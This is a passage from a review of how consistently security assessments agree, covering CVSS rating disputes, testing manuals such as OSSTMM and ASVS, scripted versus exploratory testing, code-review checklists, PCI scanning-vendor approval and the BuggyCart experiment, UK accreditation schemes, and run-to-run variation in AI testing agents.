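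Different AI models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) tested five families of models on more than 31,000 CVE entries and found that the models misjudged many of the same entries. Combining their answers improved the results only slightly. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a rating is right, much like agreement between scanners that rely on the same database.

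Some rating errors are simple to fix. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), a language model without special training wrote the inputs to the severity score, the score itself and a severity label. Its score matched the one calculated from its own inputs in only 3.4% of cases. Calculating severity from those inputs, instead of using the model's label, raised accuracy from 20.8% to 43.5%. Training the model on past ratings raised it to 69.6%, though a much simpler method based on word frequencies reached 65.3%.

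These accuracy figures depend on whose ratings count as correct. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt an older model that predicts CVSS inputs and tested it against ratings from different organisations. Its accuracy on user interaction fell by about 40% on ratings from Wordfence, the source with many disagreements over that input. A model trained on one organisation's ratings will look inaccurate when tested against those of an organisation that rates differently.

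### Whether training and clearer definitions help

Knowing about security makes people better at applying CVSS. Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*, recruited 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 security students and 19 security professionals. All attended the same introductory seminar on CVSS and then had 90 minutes to rate 30 vulnerabilities. The researchers compared their answers with those of FIRST's experts, leaving out the scope metric because even the experts disputed it.

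On the three impact inputs, the security students had 54% to 64% lower odds of an error than the untrained students. The professionals did about as well as the security students on most inputs and better on user interaction. Accuracy still varied with background after a shared seminar.

Among people who already use CVSS, experience seems to matter less. Wunder and colleagues found no effect from years of use. They also found none from FIRST's training courses, but this was a weak test because only 11 of the 196 raters had taken the course on version 3.1. Raters who consulted the official documents while scoring did about 0.4 standard deviations better, and those who correctly answered questions about the documents' rules also did better. These results partly follow from the study's design, since the researchers took the correct ratings from FIRST's own examples. Still, raters are more likely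 to agree if they all follow the same examples.

About 30% of the raters surveyed had never read FIRST's three documents on rating severity, and only about a quarter used them when rating. When asked what "availability" covers, 57% included access to data, although the user guide defines it as only whether the service works. Much of the disagreement in the survey concerned questions that FIRST had already answered, but the answers were scattered across the three documents, and the median rating took five minutes.

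More guidance may help less when a rating depends on a complicated system. CVSS lets organisations adjust a score to reflect their own network. In an experiment with 29 master's students, *Estimating the Assessment Difficulty of CVSS Environmental Metrics* found that the guidelines for doing this were significantly harder to apply to a segmented network than to a flat one.

Version 4, released in 2023, was intended to fix several of the disputed inputs. It drops scope and rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. It also splits attack complexity into two inputs and distinguishes passive user interaction from active. Zhang and colleagues report that FIRST's working group still needed several meetings after the release to clarify user interaction.

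No large experiment seems to have compared versions 3 and 4 using the same raters. The nearest evidence comes from *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), which studied threats to AI agents that make payments. After practising on two examples, eight raters each rated 15 of 25 threats, filling in version 4's 11 inputs and ten more about AI. The researchers then calculated the severity bands, and pairs of raters agreed on the band 92.3% of the time.

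This result is much better than the retest result for version 3, but the conditions were easier because the researchers removed one source of ambiguity by specifying which system design each threat applied to. The result is also less certain after correcting for chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which does this much as Cohen's kappa does, was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98.

Official scores also seem to have become more consistent. Before 2025, 48% of issuing organisations differed from NVD on at least one input in their median entry, compared with 16% in data from February 2025 to March 2026. Descriptions of ten words or fewer also became much rarer, which should help. But both percentages treat an entry as agreement if NVD did not score it. Among entries that both had scored, the figure before 2025 was 73%. If NVD has been scoring a smaller share of entries, that would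 explain some of the apparent improvement.

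## What testing manuals and checklists change

The people who rated vulnerabilities with CVSS disagreed even though they all had the same written procedure. Standardizing a whole security test is harder, because the manual must also guide the search for vulnerabilities. Such a manual is a codified methodology, which is a written procedure, checklist or standard that specifies what a test must cover and how.

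### How tightly the manuals bind a tester

The loosest manuals describe the phases of a test. NIST's 2008 guide divides a test into planning, execution and analysis. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) has seven phases, from the first talks with the client to the report. Both leave the choice of attacks largely to the tester.

The Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual (OSSTMM) is more specific, with chapters of tests for people, physical sites, wireless signals, telecommunications and data networks. Its claims are also the strongest. *OSSTMM 3* (2010), from ISECOM, the institute behind the manual, offers "test cases that result in verified facts" and aims to describe security by comparing test results "in a consistent and reliable way". Albrecht and Jensen examined this version in *The Vacuity of the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual* (2020), when it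 was still current. Only ISECOM members could read the draft of version 4.

OSSTMM turns test results into a single score, the rav. The auditor counts the ways into a system, credits its protective controls and deducts for weaknesses. A server with three open ports, for example, starts with three points against it. Two auditors who count the same things will get the same rav, so OSSTMM's promise of consistency is at least plausible for the score.

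Albrecht and Jensen object that the score conveys little about security, because what counts as secure depends on the system and the threat. They argue that OSSTMM replaces what a tester needs to know with what a tester can count, and that professionals should abandon it. They read the manual closely but did not observe testers using it, so their paper can't show whether two testers who follow OSSTMM find the same vulnerabilities.

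Albrecht and Jensen also describe a problem with any manual that fixes the steps before the tester has seen the target. If a manual doesn't cover IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, every tester who follows it will miss attacks that use IPv6. Their findings may then overlap more only because they all miss the same things, as in the hospital example. Albrecht and Jensen accept that methodologies are still useful in many cases, because targets tend to resemble one another.

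The two most prescriptive documents come from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security. Its Web Security Testing Guide lists individual tests for web applications and explains how to do them. Its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) lists security requirements for applications at three levels. Level 1 is the minimum, Level 2 is for applications that handle sensitive information, and Level 3 is for critical systems. The studies below used version 4.0.1 of the ASVS, from 2019. OWASP released version 5.0 in 2025.

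Even a single ASVS requirement can be precise in one part and vague in another. An example is requirement 2.2.1, which *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course* (Elder, Shu and colleagues, 2021) reproduces in full. It limits failed login attempts on one account to 100 per hour, and two testers can check that and get the same answer. It also requires effective defences against automated password guessing and gives examples such as delays between attempts, but testers have to decide for themselves what counts as effective.

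Someone must then turn each requirement into a test of a particular application. Under requirement 2.1.7, an application should check passwords against a list of breached ones when people register, log in or change their password. Elder and colleagues tested OpenMRS for this with an eleven-step test in which an administrator tries to create an account with the password "Passw0rd". The application passes if it rejects the password.

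Two people who run those eleven steps are unlikely to disagree about the result. But the test covers only the page where an administrator adds an account. Another tester working from the same requirement might write a test for the page where users change their passwords, and could get a different result.

Testing firms seem to draw on all these documents to develop their own methods. Albrecht and Jensen cite a 2015 survey of 32 providers, in which 10 named OSSTMM as an influence on their own methodology, 6 named PTES, and 3 each named the OWASP testing guide and the NIST guide. So even a good experiment on one published manual might be little guide to what a particular firm does.

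### Scripted and exploratory testing of OpenMRS

The OpenMRS study compared testing from a script with testing without one. The script was a set of test cases based on Level 1 of ASVS. A medical records system ought to meet at least Level 2, but Level 1 is the only level that penetration testing can check completely. Elder and colleagues set aside 44 requirements that did not apply, such as one about mail servers, and covered 63 of the remaining 87 with 131 test cases. Students on a security course wrote 86 of the test cases and researchers wrote the other 45. Two people ran each test independently, and a third ran it if their results differed.

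For the exploratory testing, 62 students each spent three hours looking for vulnerabilities however they liked. They recorded their sessions on video and wrote down the steps to reproduce each finding. They reported 484 vulnerabilities, which the researchers reduced to 185 by removing duplicates and reports they couldn't reproduce.

The table compares the results. The OWASP Top Ten lists the most critical categories of web security risk, nine of which were in the study's scope.

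| | Scripted | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct vulnerabilities | 37 | 185 |
| Of these, more severe | 32 | 165 |
| Found by no other technique in the study | 11 | 157 |
| OWASP Top Ten categories covered | 9 | 7 |
| Average vulnerabilities per hour | 0.69 | 2.22 |

The published counts imply that the two methods had about 24 vulnerabilities in common, an overlap of 0.12. Exploratory testing found about two thirds of the vulnerabilities that scripted testing found, while scripted testing found about an eighth of those that exploratory testing found.

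The totals of 37 and 185 come from very different amounts of work. The explorers spent 186 hours between them. Elder and colleagues do not give the hours for the full set of scripted tests, but at 0.69 vulnerabilities per hour, finding 37 would take about 54 hours. The average explorer reported about eight vulnerabilities, some of them invalid. A buyer who hires one or two testers should therefore not expect exploration to find five times as many vulnerabilities as scripted tests.

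The hourly rates are a fairer comparison, but each is an average of 12 self-reported figures from student teams. The exploratory rate also counts a vulnerability again each time a different team finds it. If each vulnerability is counted only once, the 62 students found about one per hour.

The order of the assignments probably favoured exploratory testing as well, since it came at the end of the course, after the students had spent months writing ASVS tests for the same application. The paper on the course suggests that this work may have deepened their understanding of security, and cites their exploratory results as evidence. If so, exploratory testing owed some of its success to ASVS. The size of this effect is unknown because the course had no comparison group that skipped ASVS.

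Counting rules also affect the results. When Elder and colleagues could not tell whether one change would fix two problems, they counted them separately, which tends to favour a method that finds many examples of the same weakness. A scripted tester checks a requirement and moves on to the next, while an exploratory tester who finds one form that accepts a malicious script is likely to try other forms. Cross-site scripting accounted for 100 of the 185 exploratory findings. After the researchers reported their results, a team helping to fix OpenMRS traced three exploratory findings on different pages to one shared search function.

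The script found vulnerabilities in nine categories and the explorers in seven, but the two extra categories both come from a single vulnerability that the researchers classified under each. The script had a clearer advantage on login and identity problems, where it found 13 vulnerabilities and the explorers found 10, even though the explorers found many more overall.

### The opposite result on three other systems

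The OpenMRS study was a replication of earlier work on three other medical records systems, in which scripted testing found 136 vulnerabilities and exploratory testing found 13. Austin and Williams covered two of those systems in 2011, and Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013) added the third in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*.

Most of this gap came from logging, the records an application keeps of who did what. Logging was the subject of 58 of the 137 test cases run on each system, and logging problems made up 99 of the 136 scripted findings. The table, based on figures Elder and colleagues compiled, shows the results with and without logging problems.

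| System | Scripted | Scripted, excluding logging | Exploratory | Exploratory hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEMR | 63 | 26 | 12 | 30 |
| Tolven | 36 | 7 | 0 | 15 |
| PatientOS | 37 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| OpenMRS | 37 | 34 | 185 | 186 |

Excluding logging, scripted testing still found more vulnerabilities than exploratory testing on the three earlier systems, 37 to 13, though the difference is no longer tenfold. Six people explored OpenEMR, but only one explored each of the other two systems. The person who spent 15 hours on Tolven found no vulnerabilities.

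The logging results show how much a script determines what testers find. ASVS Level 1 has only two logging requirements, so only 5 of the 131 OpenMRS test cases dealt with logging, and they found 3 vulnerabilities. A tester who correctly followed the older script could report many logging problems in a system where a tester who correctly followed ASVS Level 1 might report very few.

The two studies differ much more on exploratory testing than on scripted testing. Scripted testing found between 0.55 and 0.94 vulnerabilities per hour on all four systems. Exploratory testing found 0.40 per hour on OpenEMR, none on Tolven, 0.07 on PatientOS and 2.22 on OpenMRS. We'd expect this pattern if exploratory testing depends heavily on the tester and a script reduces that dependence. But the studies also tested different applications, and OpenMRS may have had more flaws that were easy to find by exploring.

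Session length could also explain part of the difference. The OpenMRS students stopped after three hours, when they may still have been finding the easier flaws. One team thought exploratory testing would find less once testers ran out of ideas. Another expected scripted testing to slow down as new test cases became harder to invent.

Both studies found that each method caught vulnerabilities the others missed. Austin and colleagues describe the sets of findings as largely independent, and recommend combining at least scripted testing and static analysis. Elder and colleagues recommend using as many techniques as an organisation's resources allow.

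### Checklists in code review

Neither study can separate the effect of a script's contents from the effect of being reminded to think about security. *Less is More*, a code review experiment, did separate them. In the experiment, 150 developers reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which contained two planted vulnerabilities. The code wrote users' email addresses and passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

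The researchers assigned developers at random to one of four groups. One received no special instructions, and another was told to look for security problems. The remaining two were told the same and given a checklist. One checklist had 22 items, cut down from the 78 in OWASP's code review guide. The other had seven, all relevant to the code under review. Both included items pointing to the two planted vulnerabilities.

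| Group | Developers | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Told to look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Same instruction, 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Same instruction, 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Instructing reviewers to look for security problems made a very large difference. Neither checklist produced a statistically significant further improvement, even though the seven-item list came close to showing reviewers where the flaws were. A general manual used on an unfamiliar system could hardly fit that system's flaws as closely.

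However, the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit from the checklists. Judging by the standard error in the statistical model, the seven-item checklist could have halved the odds of detecting the MD5 flaw, quadrupled them, or had any effect in between. Any benefit from the checklists was probably much smaller than that of the instruction.

The developers' comments suggest why the checklists added so little. Several who missed the MD5 flaw did not know the algorithm was unsafe. One had checked which algorithm the code used and judged it a good choice. A checklist item can direct a reviewer to the right line, but the reviewer still has to recognise the problem. Other developers ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review. Of the 76 who received one, 32 said it had helped, although ten said they could have found the vulnerabilities without it.

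This fits the earlier experiment, in which a warning helped many reviewers find a database injection but rarely helped them find a flaw with no well-known attack, because people can act on a reminder only if they already know what to look for.

Research on checklists for ordinary software defects is mixed. *Less is More* cites a study by Oladele and Adedayo in which undergraduates with a checklist found more issues and reported half as many false positives. It also cites three studies, two of them on requirements documents, that found no significant difference in performance. *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections* (Hatton, 2008) also found no evidence that checklists improved inspections by professional engineers.

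A checklist may help more while developers are writing the code. *Less is More* also describes a study by Smarjov, in which outside researchers were 2.92 times as likely to find a new vulnerability if the developers had not followed OWASP's checklist. Careful teams are probably more likely to follow a checklist, so the checklist may not account for the whole difference.

### A higher minimum, less spread or more in total

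A written method could help even a weak tester find certain vulnerabilities, lead two testers to report more of the same ones, or increase the total that all the testers find between them. A method that achieves one of these may have no effect on the others, or make them worse.

The evidence on penetration testing is indirect. A direct study would give a manual to one group of penetration testers, withhold it from a similar group, and have everyone test the same system. The OpenMRS study and its predecessor instead compared two techniques, and in the OpenMRS study the same students used both. Albrecht and Jensen chose to analyse OSSTMM's text rather than measure its effects in practice.

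The evidence on checklists is most encouraging about the minimum a tester will find. The lone exploratory testers of Tolven and PatientOS found one vulnerability between them. Even without logging, testing from the script found 7 on Tolven and 4 on PatientOS. One tester per system is very little to go on, but a tester who works through a list of common mistakes is at least unlikely to find nothing when some of those mistakes are present. In code review, telling developers to look for security problems clearly raised the share who found each flaw, even without a checklist.

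There is less evidence on spread, and some of it comes from how the OpenMRS students wrote their tests. Thirteen teams, working independently, used ASVS to write more than 390 test cases. Elder and colleagues kept only 86, mainly because many were duplicates but also because some were of poor quality. So a shared standard seems to lead people to similar tests. But the teams mostly chose the easier security concepts, and the researchers had to write another 45 test cases to cover more of the standard. Testers who are free to choose from a long list may agree mainly on the items that take the least effort.

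The script did not clearly make the teams' productivity more even. Elder and colleagues' published confidence intervals imply that the standard deviation between teams was roughly 35% of the average rate for scripted testing and 39% for exploratory testing. Each team's exploratory rate is an average across its members, which hides some of the variation between individuals. These rates also don't show whether two teams found the same vulnerabilities.

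Guidance that helps more reviewers find a flaw can also make their reports disagree more often. In *Less is More*, the instruction raised the share of developers who found the logging flaw from 3% to 46%. At those rates, the chance that exactly one of two independent reviewers finds it rises from about 6% to about 50%. Without the instruction, their reports would usually match because both had missed the flaw. A manager who compared only the two reports might think the instruction had made reviewers less reliable.

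How much a script adds to the total number of vulnerabilities found depends on what testers would have done without it. On OpenMRS, the scripted findings increase the 62 explorers' total by about 7%, while the explorers' findings make the script's total more than five times as large. On the three earlier systems, where exploration found little, the script supplied most of the vulnerabilities. A script therefore seems most valuable when the buyer has few testers or doubts their skill. It may lower the total if testers give up exploration to complete it, but neither study tested this.

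Knowles and colleagues concluded from their interviews that penetration testing may need standards for the phases before and after the hands-on testing, such as agreeing the scope and writing the report, but not for the testing itself. A standard report format could make two firms' reports much easier to compare, but it would not help the second firm find what the first had missed.

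## What accreditation and approved-vendor schemes change

A manual can make two firms' tests more alike only if both firms actually follow it. Accreditation, in which a body formally approves a firm or person to carry out tests, gives buyers some evidence beyond the firm's own claims. The payment-card industry makes scanning companies scan a system with known flaws before it approves them. UK schemes for human testers have relied more on documents, qualifications and samples of past work.

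### The rules for payment-card scanning

Five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes security rules for businesses that handle card payments. The council's *ASV Resource Guide* (2024) explains that under these rules, internet-facing systems must pass a scan at least once every three months. An Approved Scanning Vendor (ASV), a company on the council's list, must run the scan.

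PCI SSC's *A Risk Based Approach to Vulnerability Management in PCI DSS* describes the outcome as a pass or a fail. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) explains that a site should fail if it has any vulnerability with a CVSS score of 4.0 or more, or a flaw that the rules treat as an automatic failure, such as a database that anyone on the internet can connect to. A score of 4.0 is the lowest Medium rating, so two vendors who find the same flaw can reach opposite verdicts if one rates it Low and the other Medium.

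The rules also specify what vendors must look for. Version 3.1 of the council's guide for vendors, published in 2017 and replaced by version 4.0 by July 2024, required them to find database injection, cross-site scripting, default passwords and faulty encryption certificates, among other things. The first edition, PCI SSC's *Approved Scanning Vendors Program Guide* (2010), instructed vendors to make reasonable efforts not to break into or alter the customer's systems. This protects shops' live systems but rules out some attacks that would confirm a flaw.

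To become an approved scanning vendor, according to PCI SSC's *Become an ASV*, a company must scan a test network that imitates a typical customer's and contains deliberate vulnerabilities and misconfigurations. A council representative interviews the applicant before the scan to see how well it can establish what to scan, and again after it submits its report. Applicants who fail learn where they fell short and can pay to try again, though after three failures the council may turn them away or make them wait. Approved vendors repeat this process every year.

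PCI SSC's *Qualification Requirements for Approved Scanning Vendors (ASV)* (2017) adds that independent laboratories run the test and that vendors may not scan companies they control or invest in. The council's vendor list, *Approved Scanning Vendors*, states that approval means only that a vendor has met the requirements, and is not an endorsement.

A pass mark on a shared test can guarantee some agreement between vendors. If each vendor must find at least a share r of the planted flaws, any two of them will have an overlap of at least 2r − 1. A pass mark of 90% would guarantee an overlap of at least 0.8. A pass mark of 50% would guarantee no overlap, because two vendors could both pass by finding opposite halves. The guarantee applies only to the flaws in the test, and a customer's site may have others.

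### The BuggyCart experiment

To test how well the scheme worked for an ordinary customer, Rahaman, Wang and Yao built BuggyCart, an online shop based on the open-source software OpenCart, and gave it 35 flaws that the card industry's rules cover. Six involved how the shop stored data, such as keeping customers' card security codes, and no outside scan could have detected them. An outside scan could detect the other 29, and the rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those.

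The researchers hired six scanning services, four approved and two unapproved. Each service first scanned the shop with every flaw present. The researchers then fixed only what that service demanded and had it scan again, repeating this until the shop passed. The table shows the results for the 29 detectable flaws, with all prices converted to yearly rates.

| Service | Approved | Price per year | Flaws found | Flaws fixed to pass | Flaws left after passing |
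|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 | 21 | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 1 | Yes | $2,995 | 17 | 10 | 18 |
| Scanner 4 | Yes | $495 | 17 | 10 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 | 16 | 13 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $236 | 16 | 9 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $804 | 7 | 3 | 25 |

The last two columns add up to 28 in most rows because the published totals usually leave out one test of the shop's firewall.

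All six services certified the shop while it had at least seven serious flaws that none of them had found. Two were database injection flaws in the login pages, each scoring 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS. The shop also had a cross-site scripting flaw, sent login details without encryption, and allowed unlimited guesses at a password. The scanners each sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, which Rahaman and colleagues took as evidence that the scanners had tested for flaws such as database injection.

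Scanner 1 sent about six times as many requests as Scanner 5 but found only one more flaw. Scanner 4 turned out to use Scanner 1's scanning system, so a merchant could get the same results for a sixth of the price. A merchant who hired both to get a second opinion would have learned nothing from their perfect agreement.

General-purpose web scanners did little better on the seven flaws that every service missed. Two commercial scanners found none of them. The open-source scanner w3af found the unencrypted logins, and ZAP found one of the two database injections. The council's rules therefore required vendors to find types of flaw that scanners of the time often couldn't detect. Neither a clearer rule nor stricter approval could have fixed that on its own.

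Scanner 2 reported a database injection, but it was a false positive. The scanner had sent the shop unusual values and reported an injection because the page changed in response. The page changed only because the shop was storing its own address to reload after a customer switched currency. The researchers had to rewrite working code to get the certificate, while both real injections stayed in place.

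### Finding the same flaws but giving different verdicts

The approved services agreed closely on what they found. In the published results, Scanner 1 found everything Scanner 5 did, and Scanner 2 found everything Scanner 1 did. The table gives the overlap for each pair of scanners, first for the flaws they found and then for those the shop had to fix to pass.

| Pair of approved services | Overlap in flaws found | Overlap in flaws fixed to pass |
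|---|---|---|
| Scanners 1 and 2 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Scanners 2 and 5 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Scanners 1 and 5 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

The overlaps in the first column are much higher than the average of 0.33 for web scanners on WackoPicko with default settings. The type of flaw probably explains much of the difference. Many of BuggyCart's flaws were open ports, old software versions and bad certificates, which a scanner can often read directly from a server's responses. Of the eight flaws in the web application itself, Scanner 2 found two and the other services found none.

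High agreement between scanners would also have misled a merchant about how many flaws remained undetected. Scanner 1 found 17 flaws, including all 16 that Scanner 5 found, so the capture-recapture estimate of the total is 17 × 16 / 16 = 17. That implies the two scanners had found every flaw, but the shop had 12 more that were detectable from outside.

The services agreed more on which flaws existed than on how serious they were. All six noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet. The rules make this an automatic failure, but only Scanners 2 and 5 required a fix. The other four listed it as a low-severity or informational finding and let the shop pass. Applying the rule took no special skill, since it was explicit and the vendors had already found the flaw.

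Commercial incentives may partly explain the lenient verdicts. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a lenient vendor might make more money, because merchants who keep failing a strict scan may switch vendors. The experiment didn't test this, and some of the lenient verdicts may have been honest mistakes in applying the rules.

According to the paper's abstract, none of the six services fully complied with the rules, but the body puts the number that did not comply at five. Those five each found a flaw that required them to fail the shop and certified it anyway, which Scanner 2 never did. The abstract's figure may also include services that missed flaws they should have found, which would add Scanner 2 because it missed database injection and cross-site scripting.

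### Whether approval made a difference

The four approved services found 16 to 21 flaws. Of the two unapproved ones, Scanner 3 found 7 and Scanner 6 found 16, as many as the weakest approved service. Scanner 6 was also the only one of the six to find a default password on the shop's database administration page. Approval may have kept out very weak scanners like Scanner 3, but Rahaman and colleagues rightly say that the sample is too small to conclude that unapproved scanners are worse.

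The way the researchers chose the services makes the comparison harder to interpret. From a list of 97 approved vendors, they picked ones that seemed reputable and affordable, but two dropped out because they would not quote a price. The unapproved services they picked advertised good quality. Even a large difference between the groups would not show that approval had improved the vendors, because better companies may be more likely to apply.

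Rahaman and colleagues did not have the information to determine how the approved vendors had passed the council's own test. The council's network may have contained few flaws of the kinds the vendors missed, or the pass mark may have been low. Vendors might also have tuned their scanners to the test, or set them up more carefully for it than they do for customers.

The researchers also checked 1,203 real shopping and payment sites for 17 of the flaws, using a light scan that would not disturb the sites. On 1,031 of them (86%), they found at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. They assumed that most of these sites had passed an official scan, since merchants need one to work with a bank, but they could not confirm this, and banks may have let some merchants operate without adequate reports.

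The 86% depends heavily on one type of flaw. On 760 sites, the researchers found scripts loaded from elsewhere without a check for tampering. They scored this flaw 9.8, but only Scanner 2 had reported it on BuggyCart. Figures for some other flaws are less open to argument. For example, 169 sites (14%) did not redirect visitors to an encrypted connection, and 59 (5%) had a database port open to the internet.

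Rahaman and colleagues shared their paper with the council in May 2019. The council passed it to the companies that run the approval tests. It said that preventing vendors from gaming the tests was a priority and that it constantly changed the tests to do so. It also said that it regularly warned or removed vendors after customers complained. Complaints are a weak safeguard against missed flaws, because a merchant whose vendor misses one sees only a passing report. Merchants are more likely to complain about false alarms.

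The BuggyCart experiment is old and ran under version 3.1 of the vendor guide, so its figures may not describe today's approved scanners. Since March 2025, the council's standard has required scans from inside a company's network to log in to the systems they check wherever those systems allow it. PCI SSC explains that scans without a login miss many vulnerabilities, which matches the WackoPicko results. The requirement should make internal scans more thorough, but it does not apply to external scans like those in the BuggyCart experiment.

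Rahaman and colleagues did not name the services because some vendors' terms of service forbid customers to publish test results. These terms also make the experiment harder to repeat, and without the names, a merchant who reads the paper can't tell which vendor to choose.

### What CREST and CHECK examine

The payment-card rules also require a penetration test at least once a year, but they did not require testers to hold any certification when Knowles and colleagues reviewed them in 2016. The council's guidance recommended two UK certifications for testing firms, CREST and CHECK. CREST is an industry body that approves firms and examines individual testers. CHECK, then run by the security agency CESG, is the government scheme for testing public bodies.

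When a firm applied for membership, CREST reviewed its information security, operating procedures, testing methodology, and staff vetting and training. CREST also required the firm to have a complaints procedure, with CREST as the final arbitrator. CHECK required a methodology, examples of past reports, and a team with at least one approved leader and one approved member.

Both schemes also depend on qualifications for individuals. CREST had four tiers of qualification, and the first three called for an estimated 2,500, 6,000 and 10,000 hours of experience. CESG ran its own practical test for CHECK. *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment*, by Knowles, Baron and McGarr, calls this test a "practical assault course" and reports that CESG dropped it because it could not meet demand. CHECK then began to accept qualifications from CREST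 and two other bodies.

An exam can show that a tester can find certain flaws when looking for them. It is much weaker evidence of where the tester will look on a large network, which was probably the main source of disagreement among the ten professionals at the university.

The schemes differed more in what they did after admitting a firm. CESG reviewed CHECK reports for quality and once a year asked each firm for two examples that best showed its technical ability. CREST did not audit reports, though two people from one of its member firms thought it should. CHECK's reviewers could tell whether a report was clear and its advice sensible, but they mostly saw what testers had found and would have had to test the system again to learn what was missing. The two examples also gave little idea of how much a firm's ordinary work varied, because the firm chose its best.

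Accreditation can add inconsistency when several bodies run the same scheme. The UK government launched Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security, in 2014. Four bodies could appoint the companies that award it, and each adapted the scheme differently. For the basic certificate, only one of the four, CREST, required an external scan as well as the standard questionnaire, so two companies with the same certificate might have been through different checks. The tests for the higher level had a common specification, but some testing firms doubted that they could be consistent, because the guidelines were ambiguous.

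### Where buyers saw the inconsistency

Knowles and colleagues interviewed 32 people from testing firms, 15 clients and 9 people from the bodies that run schemes and standards (two of the 9 were also among the 32). Most interviewees thought that CREST and CHECK had done a lot to make the industry more professional, for example by encouraging firms to adopt standards for managing quality and information security. But clients struggled to tell firms apart, even those with CREST or CHECK approval. One client said that buyers needed expertise of their own to choose a tester.

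Their complaints were mostly about scoping and reporting. Some firms relied on questionnaires to work out what a client needed and rarely met the client. Some scored findings with CVSS, some with a modified version of it, and others with high, medium or low ratings or their own scoring system, so clients who changed firms could not compare one year's results with the next. Clients also wanted reports to identify the underlying causes of problems, but only seven of the 32 interviewees from testing firms said theirs did.

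Knowles and colleagues recommended three standards. The first would define terms such as "vulnerability assessment" and "penetration test" and set a minimum level of service for each. Eighteen people from testing firms and five clients supported consistent terms, although the researchers did not have time to ask everyone. The second would provide guidelines on writing reports, and the third would explain how auditors should use test results.

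Testing firms strongly opposed a compulsory scoring system because they saw their own ratings as part of what they were selling. Some suggested, as a compromise, that every report include the unmodified CVSS score next to the firm's own rating. That would show clients whether two firms disagreed about the flaw or only used different scales, though raters often disagree about CVSS scores too.

The study is weaker evidence that the testing itself was consistent. Knowles and colleagues focused the study on other phases because they knew that testers disliked the idea of standardising the technical work. They recorded opinions and did not compare firms' findings. A client can see a confusing quotation or a badly written report, but not a vulnerability that the tester missed. Larger clients, who usually had more technical staff, noticed more variation in report quality than smaller ones, so inexperienced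 buyers may miss even visible differences.

Reporting standards have gone furthest in finance. CREST's STAR framework covers long simulated attacks on critical industries, based on intelligence about real attackers. At the time of the interviews, it was mainly used in a scheme for banks called CBEST. The Bank of England has a specification for reports under STAR-FS, a STAR scheme for financial services. A specification is stricter than the guidelines proposed by Knowles and colleagues, who chose guidelines because they expected firms to resist a fixed format.

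### Testing the testers on a common target

Laboratories routinely use proficiency testing to check whether their results agree. An organiser sends samples of the same material to many laboratories and compares their measurements with a reference value. If a laboratory reports twice as much lead as a water sample contains, the organiser will notice, even if the laboratory's written procedures look fine.

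The payment-card scheme comes closest to proficiency testing, because its vendors must scan the council's test network again every year. CREST and CHECK had no such requirement for firms when Knowles and colleagues described them. The main purpose of the payment-card retest, however, is to decide whether a vendor stays on the list. If several vendors scan the same version of the network, the laboratories that run the test already have the data to calculate each vendor's recall and the overlap between any two vendors' findings. If those figures were published, even without names, merchants would learn much more from them than from a list of approved companies.

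A similar test for penetration testers would be harder to run but feasible. The researchers who recruited the ten professionals paid them $20,000 in total. Most of the remaining cost would be for building a realistic target and judging the findings. The organiser would need a new target for each round because testers talk to each other.

The organiser should also choose the testers at random from each firm's staff, because a firm's result would depend heavily on whom it sent, and it could otherwise send only its best people. It would be better still to present the target as an ordinary client, as Rahaman and colleagues did with BuggyCart, because firms might then treat it like any other job. They would have to agree in advance to occasional unannounced tests.

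The scoring should reward recall rather than agreement, and should give credit for real flaws that the organiser did not plant. If firms earned points for matching each other, their safest strategy would be to report only what the others were likely to find. Scanners 1 and 5 would have scored very well under that system because their overlap was 0.94, although each missed more than 40% of the flaws it could have detected.

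## AI agents repeating the same security test

Unlike a human tester, an AI agent has no memory of earlier runs unless someone supplies it. Researchers can therefore give one agent the same instructions and target a hundred times and compare the results.

In an early example from 2025, Sean Heelan asked OpenAI's o3 model to look for a type of memory error in part of the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) reports that o3 found one such error in 8 of 100 runs with the same prompt. At that rate, by the formula for independent reviewers, it would take 36 runs to have a 95% chance of finding the error at least once.

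### How random choices add up

A language model writes its answer in small pieces. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece and picks one at random, usually favouring the likelier ones. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours them. An agent runs some of this text as commands and uses the output to choose what to do next, so one different command can change all the output it reads afterwards.

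Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe two customers who scanned unchanged code again with an AI testing platform and got different numbers of findings. They explain this with a simple bound. If a test involves L random decisions, and two runs make the same choice at each with a probability of at most q, the chance that the runs match throughout is at most

q^L

With 100 decisions and a 95% chance of agreement at each, that is 0.6%.

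Noumi and colleagues, who built the platform, argue that removing decisions helps far more than lowering the temperature. Under the formula, though, halving the number of decisions to 50 raises the chance of a complete match to 7.7%, about the same as the 8.0% from halving the disagreement at each decision from 5% to 2.5%. The better argument for removing decisions is that a fixed rule eliminates the randomness in a decision completely. Lowering the temperature may not, since according to Anthropic's documentation its models' output can vary even at a temperature of zero.

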